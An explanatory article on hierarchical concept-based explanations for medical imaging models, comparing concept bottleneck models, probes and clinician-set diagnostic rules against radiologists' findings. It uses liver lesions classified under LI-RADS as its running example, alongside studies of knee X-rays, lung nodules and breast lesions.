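# Hierarchical concept-based explanations for medical imaging models, and how they can be checked against clinicians' findings

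## Findings, diagnoses and explanations by concept

Concept-based explanations in medical imaging tie a model's diagnosis to named findings, so that a clinician can check each one against the image. A finding is something a clinician reports seeing on an image, such as a bone spur on a knee X-ray or fluid around a lung. A concept is a named property that a model scores on an image, and in medical work the concepts are usually findings. Some developers design the model so that it must score findings before it can produce a diagnosis. Others search for findings in the internal values of a finished model that wasn't trained on them.

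Radiologists already report findings before diagnoses. In its *Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, the American College of Radiology (ACR) suggests that a report describe the findings in its body and end with an "impression", meaning a conclusion or diagnosis. The radiologist gives a specific diagnosis where possible and, where appropriate, a differential diagnosis, which lists the diseases that are still possible. A colleague who doubts the impression can check the findings against the images. But the written findings can be sparse. *Diagnosis by Composition* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 15,609 liver CT scans and their reports, whose findings sections mentioned only about 1.2 findings per lesion on average.

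An ordinary image classifier learns from images and disease labels, and goes from pixels to a probability of disease in one step, without giving any findings. Hou and colleagues call this pattern "disease-first" and the radiologist's pattern "findings-first". In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) compare such an output to a pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%". The number may well be right, but a doctor who disagrees with it has no findings to check.

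Medical imaging models are usually explained with heatmaps, which colour each region of the image by how strongly the model's output depends on it. A heatmap doesn't show which property of a region the model responds to. A bright patch over a liver lesion, for example, could reflect the lesion's density, outline or contrast uptake, or a scanner artefact in the same spot.

### A liver lesion as the running example

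For example, a patient with cirrhosis might have a 15 mm liver lesion. The hospital takes one CT scan before injecting a contrast agent and several afterwards, because radiologists judge liver lesions largely by how they take up and lose contrast. On the first scan, the lesion is darker than the surrounding liver (low density). In the arterial phase, soon after the injection, it is brighter than the liver (arterial hyperenhancement). Later it is darker than the liver again (washout), and a smooth bright rim surrounds most of it (an enhancing capsule). *Liver Imaging Reporting and Data System (LI-RADS)* (Prajapati, Dev and colleagues, 2026) gives stricter definitions of some of these findings. For instance, the arterial enhancement must be unequivocally greater than the liver's and must not be only a rim.

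Together the four findings suggest hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer in cirrhotic livers. Each is an elemental finding, which a radiologist reads directly from the image. The carcinoma is one level higher, a diagnosis defined by a combination of elemental findings.

None of the four is enough on its own. *Chapter 16 Imaging Features* (Chernyak, Sirlin and colleagues, 2018), part of the manual for the ACR's liver reporting system LI-RADS, lists what individual features could mean in a high-risk patient. Arterial hyperenhancement is consistent with hepatocellular carcinoma, but also with a small bile-duct cancer, a precancerous nodule, an abnormal connection between an artery and the portal vein, or a benign vascular tumour that fills quickly. A capsule is also consistent with an abscess.

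*Assessment of intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma with LI-RADS in the high-risk population*, an MRI study, compares 107 hepatocellular carcinomas with 107 cholangiocarcinomas (bile-duct cancers). Arterial hyperenhancement appeared in 82.2% of the hepatocellular carcinomas and 15.0% of the cholangiocarcinomas, washout in 78.5% and 7.5%, and a capsule in 94.4% and 13.1%. Requiring several of these findings together therefore excludes most cholangiocarcinomas, but any rule that requires washout misses at least the 21.5% of hepatocellular carcinomas without it. *Current State of Evidence for Use of MRI in LI‐RADS* likewise reports that adding washout to arterial hyperenhancement raises specificity (fewer false alarms) but tends to lower sensitivity (more missed cancers).

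A composition rule is a stated or learned rule for deriving a diagnosis from findings. LI-RADS has a stated rule, published in ACR's *CT/MRI LI-RADS v2018 Core* (2018), which Prajapati and colleagues list as the current version for diagnosis by CT and MRI. Its main scale runs from LR-1 (definitely benign) to LR-5 (definitely hepatocellular carcinoma). A 15 mm lesion with arterial hyperenhancement and no other major feature is LR-3, an intermediate probability of cancer. If it also has a capsule, it is LR-4, probably hepatocellular carcinoma. If it has washout, it is LR-5, with or without a capsule. A radiologist who is unsure about a feature counts it as absent. If the lesion has both a capsule and washout, a radiologist who overlooks the washout will report LR-4 and a colleague who sees it will report LR-5, and they can quickly find the cause of their disagreement by comparing findings.

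Hou and colleagues build their model around a fixed rule of this sort, which requires all four findings for the same cancer. They derived the rule partly from LI-RADS, but LI-RADS gives low density on CT no formal role in its categories and does not require a capsule. Experts can therefore write different rules even for a tumour with unusually detailed guidelines, and whether a diagnosis follows from the findings depends on which rule is used.

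### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers used the findings-first order in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but neural networks that predicted labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate than those early versions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks and set its standard form in machine learning.

A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction as ŷ = f(g(x)), where x is the image. The concept predictor, g, turns the image into k scores, one for each concept in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The diagnosis predictor, f, turns those scores into a diagnosis. For the liver lesion, k could be 4, and g could be a neural network that scores low density, arterial hyperenhancement, washout and capsule. The diagnosis predictor could be anything from a small neural network to a lookup table like the one in LI-RADS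 (which would also need the lesion's size as an input). The model is called a "bottleneck" because f never receives the image, so the pixels can affect the diagnosis only through the concept scores.

A concept bottleneck model takes little engineering to build. The developer resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty whenever a unit's value differs from the clinician's label for its concept. Most of the effort goes into labelling, because every training image needs its concepts marked as well as its diagnosis. After training, the model needs only the image. In their medical example, Koh and colleagues use knee X-rays to predict the severity of osteoarthritis on a four-level scale, with ten graded variables, such as joint-space narrowing and bone spurs, as the concepts.

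They compare three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits g to predict the clinicians' concept labels from the images, and separately fits f to predict the diagnosis from those same labels. The two parts meet only when the model goes into use, and f then has to work with g's imperfect scores in place of the true labels it learned from.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, and then fits f to the scores that g produces. This lets f adapt to g's weaknesses, for instance by giving washout less weight if g scores washout badly.
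- Joint training fits both parts at once. It minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_j(g_j(x), c_j), added up over the training images, where y is the true diagnosis and c_j the clinician's label for concept j. L_Y measures the error in the diagnosis, L_j the error in concept j, and the weight λ sets how much the concept errors count.

λ sets how much the concept labels matter in joint training. As it approaches zero, the labels stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary classifier with a narrow layer whose units are still named after findings. As it approaches infinity, joint training becomes sequential training. At values in between, training can move g's scores away from the clinicians' labels wherever that helps the diagnosis, and a score may carry information beyond what its name means, which the literature calls leakage.

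Some other designs also output concepts and are easy to mistake for bottlenecks. A multi-task model predicts the concepts and the diagnosis side by side from shared internal values, so overwriting its washout score does not change the diagnosis. A model with a side channel feeds f both the concept scores and the image. Overwriting its washout score does change the diagnosis, but the side channel may still carry the original evidence about washout, so the effect of the overwrite cannot be isolated.

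In a strict bottleneck, a clinician can replace a single score and rerun f. The literature calls this correction a "test-time intervention". Suppose g misses the washout in the 15 mm lesion and f is the LI-RADS table. The model returns LR-4. When the radiologist sets washout to "present" and reruns f, the model returns LR-5.

Correcting a concept changes the model's prediction but not the patient's condition. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling might accompany a high arthritis grade without causing it, yet correcting a wrong swelling score could still improve the predicted grade. A concept therefore has to be informative about the diagnosis, but it need not cause the disease.

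### Reading concepts out of a finished model

Many models now in clinical use have no bottleneck. For these models, a researcher can fit a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal values for an image to predict whether a concept is present. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) also measured whether the model's output responds to the concept.

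To test washout, a researcher would collect some images that show it and a comparison set of random images, feed both to the model, and record the values at one of its layers. A linear classifier then finds the boundary that best separates the two groups of values. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the washout images. If v is this vector scaled to length one, the directional derivative ∇h(a)·v is the rate at which the diagnosis score h changes as the layer's values a move a tiny step in that direction. Kim and colleagues compute this derivative for every image of a given diagnosis and report the share for which it is positive. Since even a meaningless set of images yields a vector, they repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with fresh random comparison images, and keep only concepts whose share differs reliably from one half.

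"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" (Kim et al., 2018) applied concept activation vectors to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the model was sensitive to the findings doctors use for that grade. For grade 1, it was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm that belongs to a higher grade, and it often rated grade 1 eyes as grade 2. A doctor could act on this information, but heatmaps probably would not have revealed it. In another experiment in the paper, people who studied heatmaps picked the more important of two concepts only 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

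Probes can be used without retraining the model, and Kim and colleagues found 30 pictures enough for some concepts. But the model may not have learned a concept in a form that a linear probe can find. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues predicted the concepts with a root mean square error of 0.68 using probes on a standard model, and 0.53 using a bottleneck model.

Even if a probe is accurate, its direction for washout may partly be a direction for capsules too, because the two tend to occur in the same tumours. Kim and colleagues observe that related concepts often give vectors that are far from perpendicular. Koh and colleagues point out that it is then unclear how to edit the model's internal values so that only washout changes. Probes can suggest that a model is sensitive to something like washout, but they do not offer a clean way to correct a single finding, as a bottleneck does.

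### Three meanings of "hierarchy"

Researchers describe quite different arrangements of concepts as hierarchical. It is worth keeping them apart, because a mistake spreads differently in each.

In a hierarchy of composition, the upper level is a diagnosis or composite finding, and the lower level contains the findings that make it up. For example, hepatocellular carcinoma is above arterial hyperenhancement, washout, capsule and other findings. A capsule alone is not enough for a diagnosis of carcinoma, but one wrong finding can change the diagnosis, and a clinician can trace the diagnosis back through the rule that combines the findings to see which one changed it.

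In a hierarchy of kind, the lower concept is a special case of the upper one, so if the lower concept is present, the upper one must be too. For example, consolidation, where something other than air fills the air spaces of the lung, is a kind of opacity, the general term for an abnormally white area on a chest X-ray. Hou and colleagues apply such a rule when they label their training scans, so low density on the scan without contrast implies low density. In liver imaging, ACR's *LIRADS Lexicon Table* (2023) treats rim and nonrim enhancement as subtypes of arterial hyperenhancement. The nonrim type counts towards hepatocellular carcinoma, while the rim type points to LR-M, the category for lesions that are probably or definitely malignant but not necessarily hepatocellular. A model that confuses the two correctly identifies enhancement in the arterial phase but gets the subtype wrong, and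 the diagnosis depends on the subtype.

A location hierarchy nests parts of the body, such as a lobe within a lung or a segment within the liver. Anything in the lobe is also in the lung, just as anything that belongs to a kind also belongs to the broader kinds above it. But a lobe is not a kind of lung, and a lesion's position does not determine whether it washes out. If a diagram uses the same arrows for all of these links, readers may treat "is part of the evidence for", "is a kind of" and "lies inside" as the same relation.

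### Three questions and two measures

Suppose a model diagnoses the example lesion as hepatocellular carcinoma and gives the four findings as its reasons. Checking this explanation means asking whether each finding is present on the image, whether the diagnosis follows from the findings, and whether the model used those findings to reach the diagnosis.

All four findings may be present in a patient for whom the diagnosis does not follow. ACR restricts LI-RADS to adults at high risk of hepatocellular carcinoma, chiefly those with cirrhosis, chronic hepatitis B, or a current or earlier case of the cancer. In the general population the cancer is so rare that, according to Chernyak and colleagues, no combination of features makes it certain, because a lesion that meets the criteria may be an unusual form of something else. Even when the findings are present and the diagnosis follows, the model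 may have based its answer on some peculiarity of the scanner.

Aktas and colleagues have two terms that help describe this last case. An explanation is plausible if it matches what a clinician would expect, and faithful if it reflects the computation the model performed. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, since a clinician cannot tell these from faithful ones by looking. Experiments on the model are therefore needed to establish whether it uses the findings. A strict bottleneck helps because f receives only the scores as input, but it does not guarantee that the score called "washout" responds to washout.

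Studies often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), both for single findings and for diagnoses. It is the chance that a model gives a random patient with a condition a higher score than a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked, a model that scored every patient too high by the same amount would keep its AUROC but produce more false alarms at any fixed threshold. A high AUROC for a diagnosis also doesn't show whether the model used the relevant findings to reach it.

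Kappa measures agreement between two readers, or between a reader and a model, after allowing for chance. If p_o is the share of cases on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "present", then κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. If two radiologists agree about washout in 90 of 100 lesions and each reports it in half of them, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80. If each reports it in 80 lesions instead, p_e rises to 0.68 and kappa falls to about 0.69, because two readers who usually say "present" will often agree by chance.

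In *Assessment of intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma with LI-RADS in the high-risk population*, an MRI study of 214 tumours, kappa between readers was 0.944 for arterial hyperenhancement, 0.886 for washout and 0.785 for the capsule. These values are high enough to make the findings reasonable to check a model against. Of the three, I would expect the capsule to produce the most disagreements between a model and a radiologist in which neither is clearly wrong. Readers can also agree and be wrong, since both can mistake the same artefact for a capsule.

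## Accuracy tests of models with a single layer of findings

In a strict bottleneck, the diagnosis predictor receives only the predicted concepts. If the vocabulary omits something important, or the concept predictor misreads a finding, the diagnosis predictor has no other information from the image to correct the error. Such a model might therefore be expected to diagnose less accurately than an ordinary classifier. Researchers have mostly tested this by training both kinds of model on the same images, and the results vary with the disease, the labels and how strict the bottleneck is.

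### A lung-nodule network that can bypass its findings

An early comparison used lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may be cancer. Shen, Han and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network*, built a network that predicts whether a nodule is malignant, along with five features that radiologists rate: how sharp its margin is, how solid its texture looks, how round it is (sphericity), how clearly it stands out from the surrounding lung (subtlety), and whether it contains calcium.

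The malignancy output can bypass these features because it receives the general image features from which the five feature branches start, as well as internal values from the branches. Those internal values come from a layer before the branches' final scores, so a radiologist who overwrote the margin score would not change the malignancy prediction.

On 4,252 nodule annotations, the network reached an AUROC of 0.856 for malignancy, against 0.847 for the same network without the branches that predict findings. Its AUROC was higher in all four rounds of testing, by 0.006 to 0.012. Predicting the findings therefore did not reduce performance in this test, but the network's malignancy prediction did not have to depend on them. The malignancy labels recorded the radiologists' own suspicion from the scans, not biopsy results. AUROC for the findings ranged from 0.930 for calcification to 0.568 for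 sphericity, which is little better than guessing.

Two of the published cases show that a model's findings can be wrong when its diagnosis is right, and vice versa. In one, the network correctly labels a nodule benign but gets margin, texture, sphericity and subtlety wrong. In the other, it gets all five features right but labels a benign nodule malignant. A radiologist who judged each diagnosis by the accuracy of its findings would have misjudged both.

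*Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (Narayanan, 2026) tested spiculation (spikes radiating from the nodule's edge) and lobulation (a lobed outline), which Shen and colleagues had left out because the dataset labelled them inconsistently. Adding them as side tasks raised the AUROC from 0.552 to 0.558, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.087 to 0.090. This is weak evidence either way, because both networks performed close to chance and the interval is far too wide to show a gain as small as the one in 2018.

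### The knee X-ray study

Koh and colleagues made the comparison with a true bottleneck. They used 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, where each data point is one knee at one visit. The ten graded findings include bone spurs, joint-space narrowing and sclerosis (hardened bone), and the severity grade runs from 0 to 3. The table gives root mean square errors, so lower is better.

| Model | Severity error | Concept error |
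|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Multi-task model | 0.425 | – |
| Standard model | 0.441 | 0.680 (probes) |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task. The joint and sequential versions were slightly more accurate than the standard model, but a difference of 0.023 of a grade would hardly matter to a patient. The concept errors are measured in standard deviations, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. An error of 0.53 means the bottlenecks captured roughly 72% of the variation in the findings, compared with 54% for probes on the standard model.

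The sequential bottleneck also matched the standard model with about a quarter of the data, which reduces the number of images needed more than it reduces the labelling work.

Koh and colleagues explain when a bottleneck should help with a simplified case, in which all relationships are linear and the diagnosis depends on the image only through the concepts. Suppose there are k concepts and d image measurements, and the labels contain noise of variance σ_C² for the concepts and σ_Y² for the diagnosis. With a very large training set,

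(excess error of an independent bottleneck) / (excess error of a standard model) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where excess error is the error beyond what even the best model would make. With ten image measurements per concept and four times as much noise variance in the diagnosis as in the concepts, the bound is 0.28. If the concepts have four times as much as the diagnosis, it rises to 0.82. A few cleanly labelled findings are therefore a real advantage. But the bound never exceeds 1, because the simplified case assumes away the main risk of a bottleneck, a missing finding.

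Knee arthritis comes unusually close to this ideal, since radiologists use these same findings to assign the severity grade. The labels may also have helped, because some of them already reflect the diagnosis. The project that collected the X-rays assessed most findings only in participants who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and Koh and colleagues entered zero for everyone else. They also dropped eight of the 18 available findings because at least 95% of the training images lacked them and including them made the severity predictions worse. Cysts were among the dropped findings, so the model has no cyst score for a clinician to correct.

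In the same paper, bottlenecks were less accurate than the standard model on a different task, identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes. The standard model was wrong on 17.5% of photographs, the joint bottleneck on 19.9%, and the other two bottlenecks on about 24%.

### Newer tests on nodules, breast lesions and skin

Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026), in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, used two foundation models, large networks that had already learned general features from CT scans. They fitted linear concept predictors for eight findings, then predicted malignancy from the eight scores and the nodule's size. Their malignancy predictions were no better than those from size alone, both on 581 nodules from the screening trial that supplied the training data and on 2,487 from another centre.

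Both bottlenecks beat classifiers that used the foundation models' raw features, which reached 0.60 and 0.67 at the other centre. But those classifiers did not receive the nodule's size, so the comparison doesn't show that the findings helped.

*Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a side channel, like that of Shen and colleagues. Its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.79 on a dataset from another source. Both figures are for relatively clear cases, because the researchers excluded nodules that radiologists had rated as intermediate, which made up 58.5% of the original set.

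The same paper also compares a version that diagnoses from the concepts alone with one that diagnoses from the image features alone, which gives a direct estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using only the concepts. On 162 validation nodules, the concept-only version had an AUROC of 0.944 and the image-feature version 0.953. With thresholds at which each version caught 91.7% of the malignant nodules, the concept-only version correctly cleared 80.7% of the 114 benign ones and the image-feature version 91.2%, which means 22 false alarms instead of 10. Each version was trained only once, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a tiny difference in AUROC can evidently come with a difference in false alarms that a clinic would notice.

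*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) addresses the problem that few patients have concept labels. For patients without them, training pushes the average concept scores for benign and malignant lesions towards the known frequency of each finding in that group. The weight of each finding in the diagnosis predictor starts at the log-odds of cancer with the finding minus the log-odds without it. These starting weights matter more for the concept scores than any other part of the method. Without them, the model loses roughly a third to three-fifths of its gain over a plain bottleneck, depending on the type of lesion.

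The table compares these results. Ma and Gilhuijs's figures are averages over settings where 0% to 20% of patients had concept labels.

| Images and model | Concepts | Concept accuracy | Diagnosis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules, Tushar and colleagues | 8, plus size | At most 24% of variation explained | 0.86; 0.72–0.73 at another centre |
| The same nodules, size alone | – | – | 0.86; 0.73 at another centre |
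| Lung nodules, Ali and colleagues | 8 | Weighted kappa 0.19–0.57 for six graded findings | 0.94; 0.79 on another dataset |
| Breast masses, Ma and Gilhuijs, plain bottleneck | 18 | AUROC 0.585 | 0.819 |
| Breast masses, with known frequencies | 18 | AUROC 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Breast calcifications, plain bottleneck | 14 | AUROC 0.615 | 0.763 |
| Breast calcifications, with known frequencies | 14 | AUROC 0.757 | 0.758 |
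| Lung nodules, plain bottleneck | 7 | AUROC 0.547 | 0.672 |
| Lung nodules, with known frequencies | 7 | AUROC 0.629 | 0.773 |

*A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) builds a bottleneck for skin lesions from ready-made models. A vision-language model, which matches images with text, scores each concept. A language model then takes the list of concepts in plain words and outputs "melanoma" or "nevus" (an ordinary mole). Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was higher than a standard bottleneck's by 8%, 1.5% and 5% on three datasets. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they come from the best pairing of models on each dataset, and the first dataset had only 40 test images per round. Using concepts also worked better than matching the image directly to the name of the disease,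 but that baseline is easier to beat than a classifier trained for the task.

A veterinary study shows a clearer loss of accuracy. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) grades pain in sheep on three levels from images of their faces. The model with a bottleneck of eight numbers agreed less with the reference grades (kappa 0.524) than the model without one (kappa 0.609).

On this evidence, a bottleneck reduces accuracy little or not at all when the findings nearly define the diagnosis, as they do in the knee. It is likely to reduce accuracy somewhat in other cases, and for lung nodules it is hard to show that adding the findings improves on a measurement of size alone.

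### Weighing findings as clinicians do

A concept bottleneck model can identify findings accurately and still combine them in ways that no clinician would. Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to prevent this in a model that sorts white blood cells into five types using 11 concepts. A pathologist looked at 50 images and ranked how much each concept matters for each type. For example, granule colour matters greatly for recognising an eosinophil, while cell shape hardly matters. During training, the method sets one concept at a time to zero and measures how much the predicted probability changes. An added penalty favours large changes for concepts the pathologist ranked high and small changes for those ranked low.

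On new images from the original source, F1 (a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) was above 99 with or without this guidance. The scores differed more on images with other stains and microscopes. On one such set, F1 was 66.3 for the plain bottleneck, 67.4 with random rankings and 70.5 with the pathologist's rankings. On another, the scores were 54.5, 52.7 and 58.4. The comparison with random rankings suggests that the pathologist's knowledge helped, and not just the extra disturbance during training. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and the knowledge came from one person.

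A skin model with 22 concepts also improved on images from a different collection, by 1.3 to 4.4 points across six network designs. These experiments compare bottlenecks with one another, so they don't measure how much accuracy a model loses by using one. If the diagnosis predictor is simple enough, users can also inspect how it weighs the concepts. *WBCAtt+* (2026), a dataset of annotated blood cells, comes with a linear classifier that receives only the attribute probabilities. Users can test how its prediction changes if the granules are purple instead of pink.

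Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, built a radiologist's knowledge into the structure of their model. The radiologist marked the link between each of 11 findings and six diagnostic labels as strong, weak or absent. Training can adjust the strength of a link but cannot add one that the radiologist marked absent. The model treats diseases as causes of findings and uses Bayes' rule to infer the diseases from the findings. Suppose pneumonia produces an opacity with probability 0.6, heart failure with probability 0.3, and other causes with probability 0.1. A patient with both diseases then has an opacity with probability 1 − (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.75.

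On a dataset of 40,083 chest X-rays, this model reached an AUROC of 0.797. A version that learned all its links from the data reached 0.763, a plain bottleneck 0.736, and a direct image classifier 0.683. Comparing the first two models is the most informative because they differ only in their links. The direct classifier scored so low that poor training may explain part of its deficit. Rafferty and colleagues used lists of phrases to extract both the findings and the diagnoses from the same written reports, which may make the findings look more predictive than separately labelled findings would.

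### What accuracy figures can hide

Suppose a model for the 15 mm liver lesion identifies low density, arterial hyperenhancement and capsule with 95% accuracy each, and washout with 55%. Its average accuracy is a respectable 85%, but it is close to chance on washout, the finding that decides between LR-4 and LR-5 for this lesion.

A model's average accuracy can hide a concept that it predicts badly. *TRACE* (2026) is a concept bottleneck model that assesses whether glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, is responding to treatment. Two concepts based on tumour volume had accuracies of 0.99 and 0.97, but a third, which flags growth from the tumour's diameters, had 0.40. The three average 0.79, even though the third is less accurate than always giving the more common answer to a yes-or-no question.

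Accuracy can also mislead when some findings are rare. Ali and colleagues report 90% accuracy for calcification, but only 45% when every type of calcification counts equally. Their model was 100% accurate on internal structure because all the test nodules fell into the same category. In the sheep study, a pooled concept accuracy of 0.80 didn't show how well the model recognized rare signs of pain, and the paper recommends reporting how many true cases of each concept the model finds.

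A model's score doesn't always measure the distinction that matters for diagnosis. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.849 for a model of seven skin features. This score counts both typical and atypical pigment networks as "present", although an atypical network points to melanoma and a typical one to a harmless mole.

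Diagnostic accuracy is an even weaker measure of whether a model's findings are correct. On breast masses, Ma and Gilhuijs's plain bottleneck model diagnosed almost as well as their improved one (0.819 against 0.825), although the plain model's concept scores were not much better than guessing. *Clarity* (2026) likewise finds that models can predict well while their concepts are substantially wrong. One possible explanation is leakage.

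Some concept names don't describe a finding that a clinician could check. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shows melanoma predictions from several models with automatically built vocabularies. The concept that contributes most is "cancer" in one model's prediction and "magnesium" in another's.

Ali and colleagues tested whether their finished model used its concept scores. They replaced the scores with zeros, averages, other patients' scores, or the radiologists' ratings. The predicted probability of cancer moved by less than 0.003 on average, and no nodule's diagnosis changed.

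## Models whose levels are set by clinicians

A network that learns from data how to combine findings may give them almost no weight, as the lung-nodule model of Ali and colleagues did. Clinicians can prevent this by deciding beforehand how findings lead to a diagnosis. Some developers let clinicians set the whole rule for combining findings, others only the links the rule may use, and others only the list of concepts the model must name. The more developers leave to training, the less a clinician can conclude about a diagnosis from checking its findings.

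### A fixed rule over 40 liver findings

Hou and colleagues set the whole diagnostic rule themselves instead of having the model learn any of it in training. Radiologists on their team reviewed published guidelines and listed 40 liver findings in 12 categories, such as density, margin and enhancement in each contrast phase. They then defined seven diagnoses, each by two to five findings that must all be present. A simple cyst requires water density, homogeneous density, a well-defined margin, a round or oval shape and no arterial enhancement. Focal nodular hyperplasia, a benign growth, shares two of its five required findings with hepatocellular carcinoma: low density before contrast and arterial hyperenhancement that isn't only a rim.

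The model divides the region around the liver into 110,592 blocks of about 3 × 3 × 20 mm. For each finding it produces a map, which gives every block a probability that the finding is present there. These 40 maps are all that the model learns to predict. The score for disease k in a block is then

S_k = Σ_m a_m · exp(−βa_m) / Σ_j exp(−βa_j),

where a_m is the probability of finding m, both sums run over the findings that disease k requires, and β is 10. This is a "soft minimum", a weighted average in which low probabilities count most. A finding that scores 0.1 below another gets about 2.7 times its weight, and one that scores 0.5 below gets about 148 times. One clearly absent finding therefore pulls the result down almost to its own score. The highest value anywhere on the scan is the scan's score for the disease, and clusters of blocks above a threshold are the predicted lesions. Because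 the formula works block by block, washout in one lesion and a capsule around another don't add up to a carcinoma.

The formula has no learned parameters, so when guidelines change, clinicians can revise a definition without retraining the model. According to Chernyak (2024), the main change to LI-RADS in 2018 was that lesions of 10 to 19 mm with arterial hyperenhancement and washout no longer had to be visible on ultrasound to count as LR-5.

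But a soft minimum can't reproduce LI-RADS, which counts findings instead of requiring all of them. ACR's *LI-RADS® v2017 CT/MRI Core* (2017) classifies a lesion of at least 20 mm with nonrim arterial hyperenhancement as LR-5 if it also has at least one of washout, a capsule, or sufficient growth since an earlier scan. A 25 mm lesion with this enhancement and washout but no capsule is therefore LR-5, yet it scores low under the soft minimum. None of the 40 findings covers growth.

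When the training data included every disease, the fixed rule did not reduce accuracy. Hou and colleagues trained on 12,487 of their 15,609 scans and tested on 1,563. Their findings-based model had an average AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.915 and 0.916 for two versions of the same network that predict diseases directly. With a tenth of the training scans, it still scored higher than the version trained on disease names (0.725 versus 0.700).

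### Diseases the model has never seen

In the more demanding experiment, Hou and colleagues took each of six diseases in turn, discarded every training scan that showed it, trained a new model on the rest, and tested whether that model could find the missing disease from its definition. This is possible because the model recognises a finding by comparing image features with a numerical representation of the finding's name. It can therefore be applied to a finding without labelled examples if the name is similar enough to names it has learned. The comparison models received the unseen disease's name rather than its definition.

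The table gives AUROC and sensitivity at 95% specificity, which is the share of affected scans a model detects when it wrongly flags 5% of unaffected scans.

| Unseen disease | AUROC, findings | AUROC, same network with disease names | AUROC, best of three published models | Sensitivity, findings | Sensitivity, best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatocellular carcinoma | 0.834 | 0.691 | 0.811 | 0.074 | 0.212 |
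| Cholangiocarcinoma | 0.932 | 0.828 | 0.870 | 0.578 | 0.113 |
| Metastasis | 0.846 | 0.765 | 0.828 | 0.290 | 0.208 |
| Haemangioma (benign vascular tumour) | 0.839 | 0.776 | 0.807 | 0.240 | 0.302 |
| Focal nodular hyperplasia | 0.801 | 0.532 | 0.796 | 0.198 | 0.088 |
| Cyst | 0.809 | 0.689 | 0.803 | 0.257 | 0.246 |

The model that works from findings has the highest AUROC for all six diseases, though its lead over the best published model is too small to be statistically reliable for focal nodular hyperplasia and cysts. At 95% specificity, however, it detects only about 7 of every 100 scans with hepatocellular carcinoma, while one published model detects nearly three times as many. Lesions are also hard to locate. The model's Dice score, which measures overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), is 0.376 for hepatocellular carcinoma and 0.059 for cysts, though both scores are the highest in the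 comparison.

Hou and colleagues also wrote definitions for two rare diseases that their catalogue was not built for, and tested them on scans from another institution. They defined an abscess by cystic composition and rim arterial enhancement, and the model reached an AUROC of 0.890 on 176 abscess scans. For hepatoblastoma, a childhood liver cancer, it reached 0.829 on 43 scans, while the version with disease names reached 0.558. However, the comparison scans had no liver lesions, so these results don't show that the model can tell an abscess from a metastasis, whose definition also requires rim enhancement. The hepatoblastoma definition is close to that of hepatocellular carcinoma without the capsule, so many hepatocellular carcinomas would probably score high on it.

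### Has a finding map learned the finding?

How this model learned its findings is open to a serious objection, because Hou and colleagues label every training lesion with all the findings its disease requires, whether or not the radiologist reported them. A language model adds any other findings mentioned in the report. A radiologist checked 200 of these additions and found them all faithful to the reports, but the required findings come from the disease label alone.

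Of the seven diagnoses, only hepatocellular carcinoma requires a capsule or nonperipheral washout (metastasis requires peripheral washout). Apart from mentions in reports, the training target for the capsule map is therefore the whole area of each hepatocellular carcinoma, although a capsule is only a rim. A network could meet this target by learning to recognise hepatocellular carcinoma and labelling it "capsule". Its diagnoses might be accurate, but it would report washout in carcinomas that have none. In the MRI comparison of 214 tumours, 21.5% of hepatocellular carcinomas had no washout. If the share is similar in these CT scans, about one in five of the washout labels on carcinomas is wrong.

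The unseen-disease test addresses part of this objection. A model trained without any hepatocellular carcinomas can't have learned to recognize that disease and label it as a finding. It could still learn arterial hyperenhancement and low density before contrast from focal nodular hyperplasia, but at least one of the other required findings had no labels, so the model had to infer it from the similarity of names. Something in the maps evidently carries over from one disease to another, and does so better than disease names.

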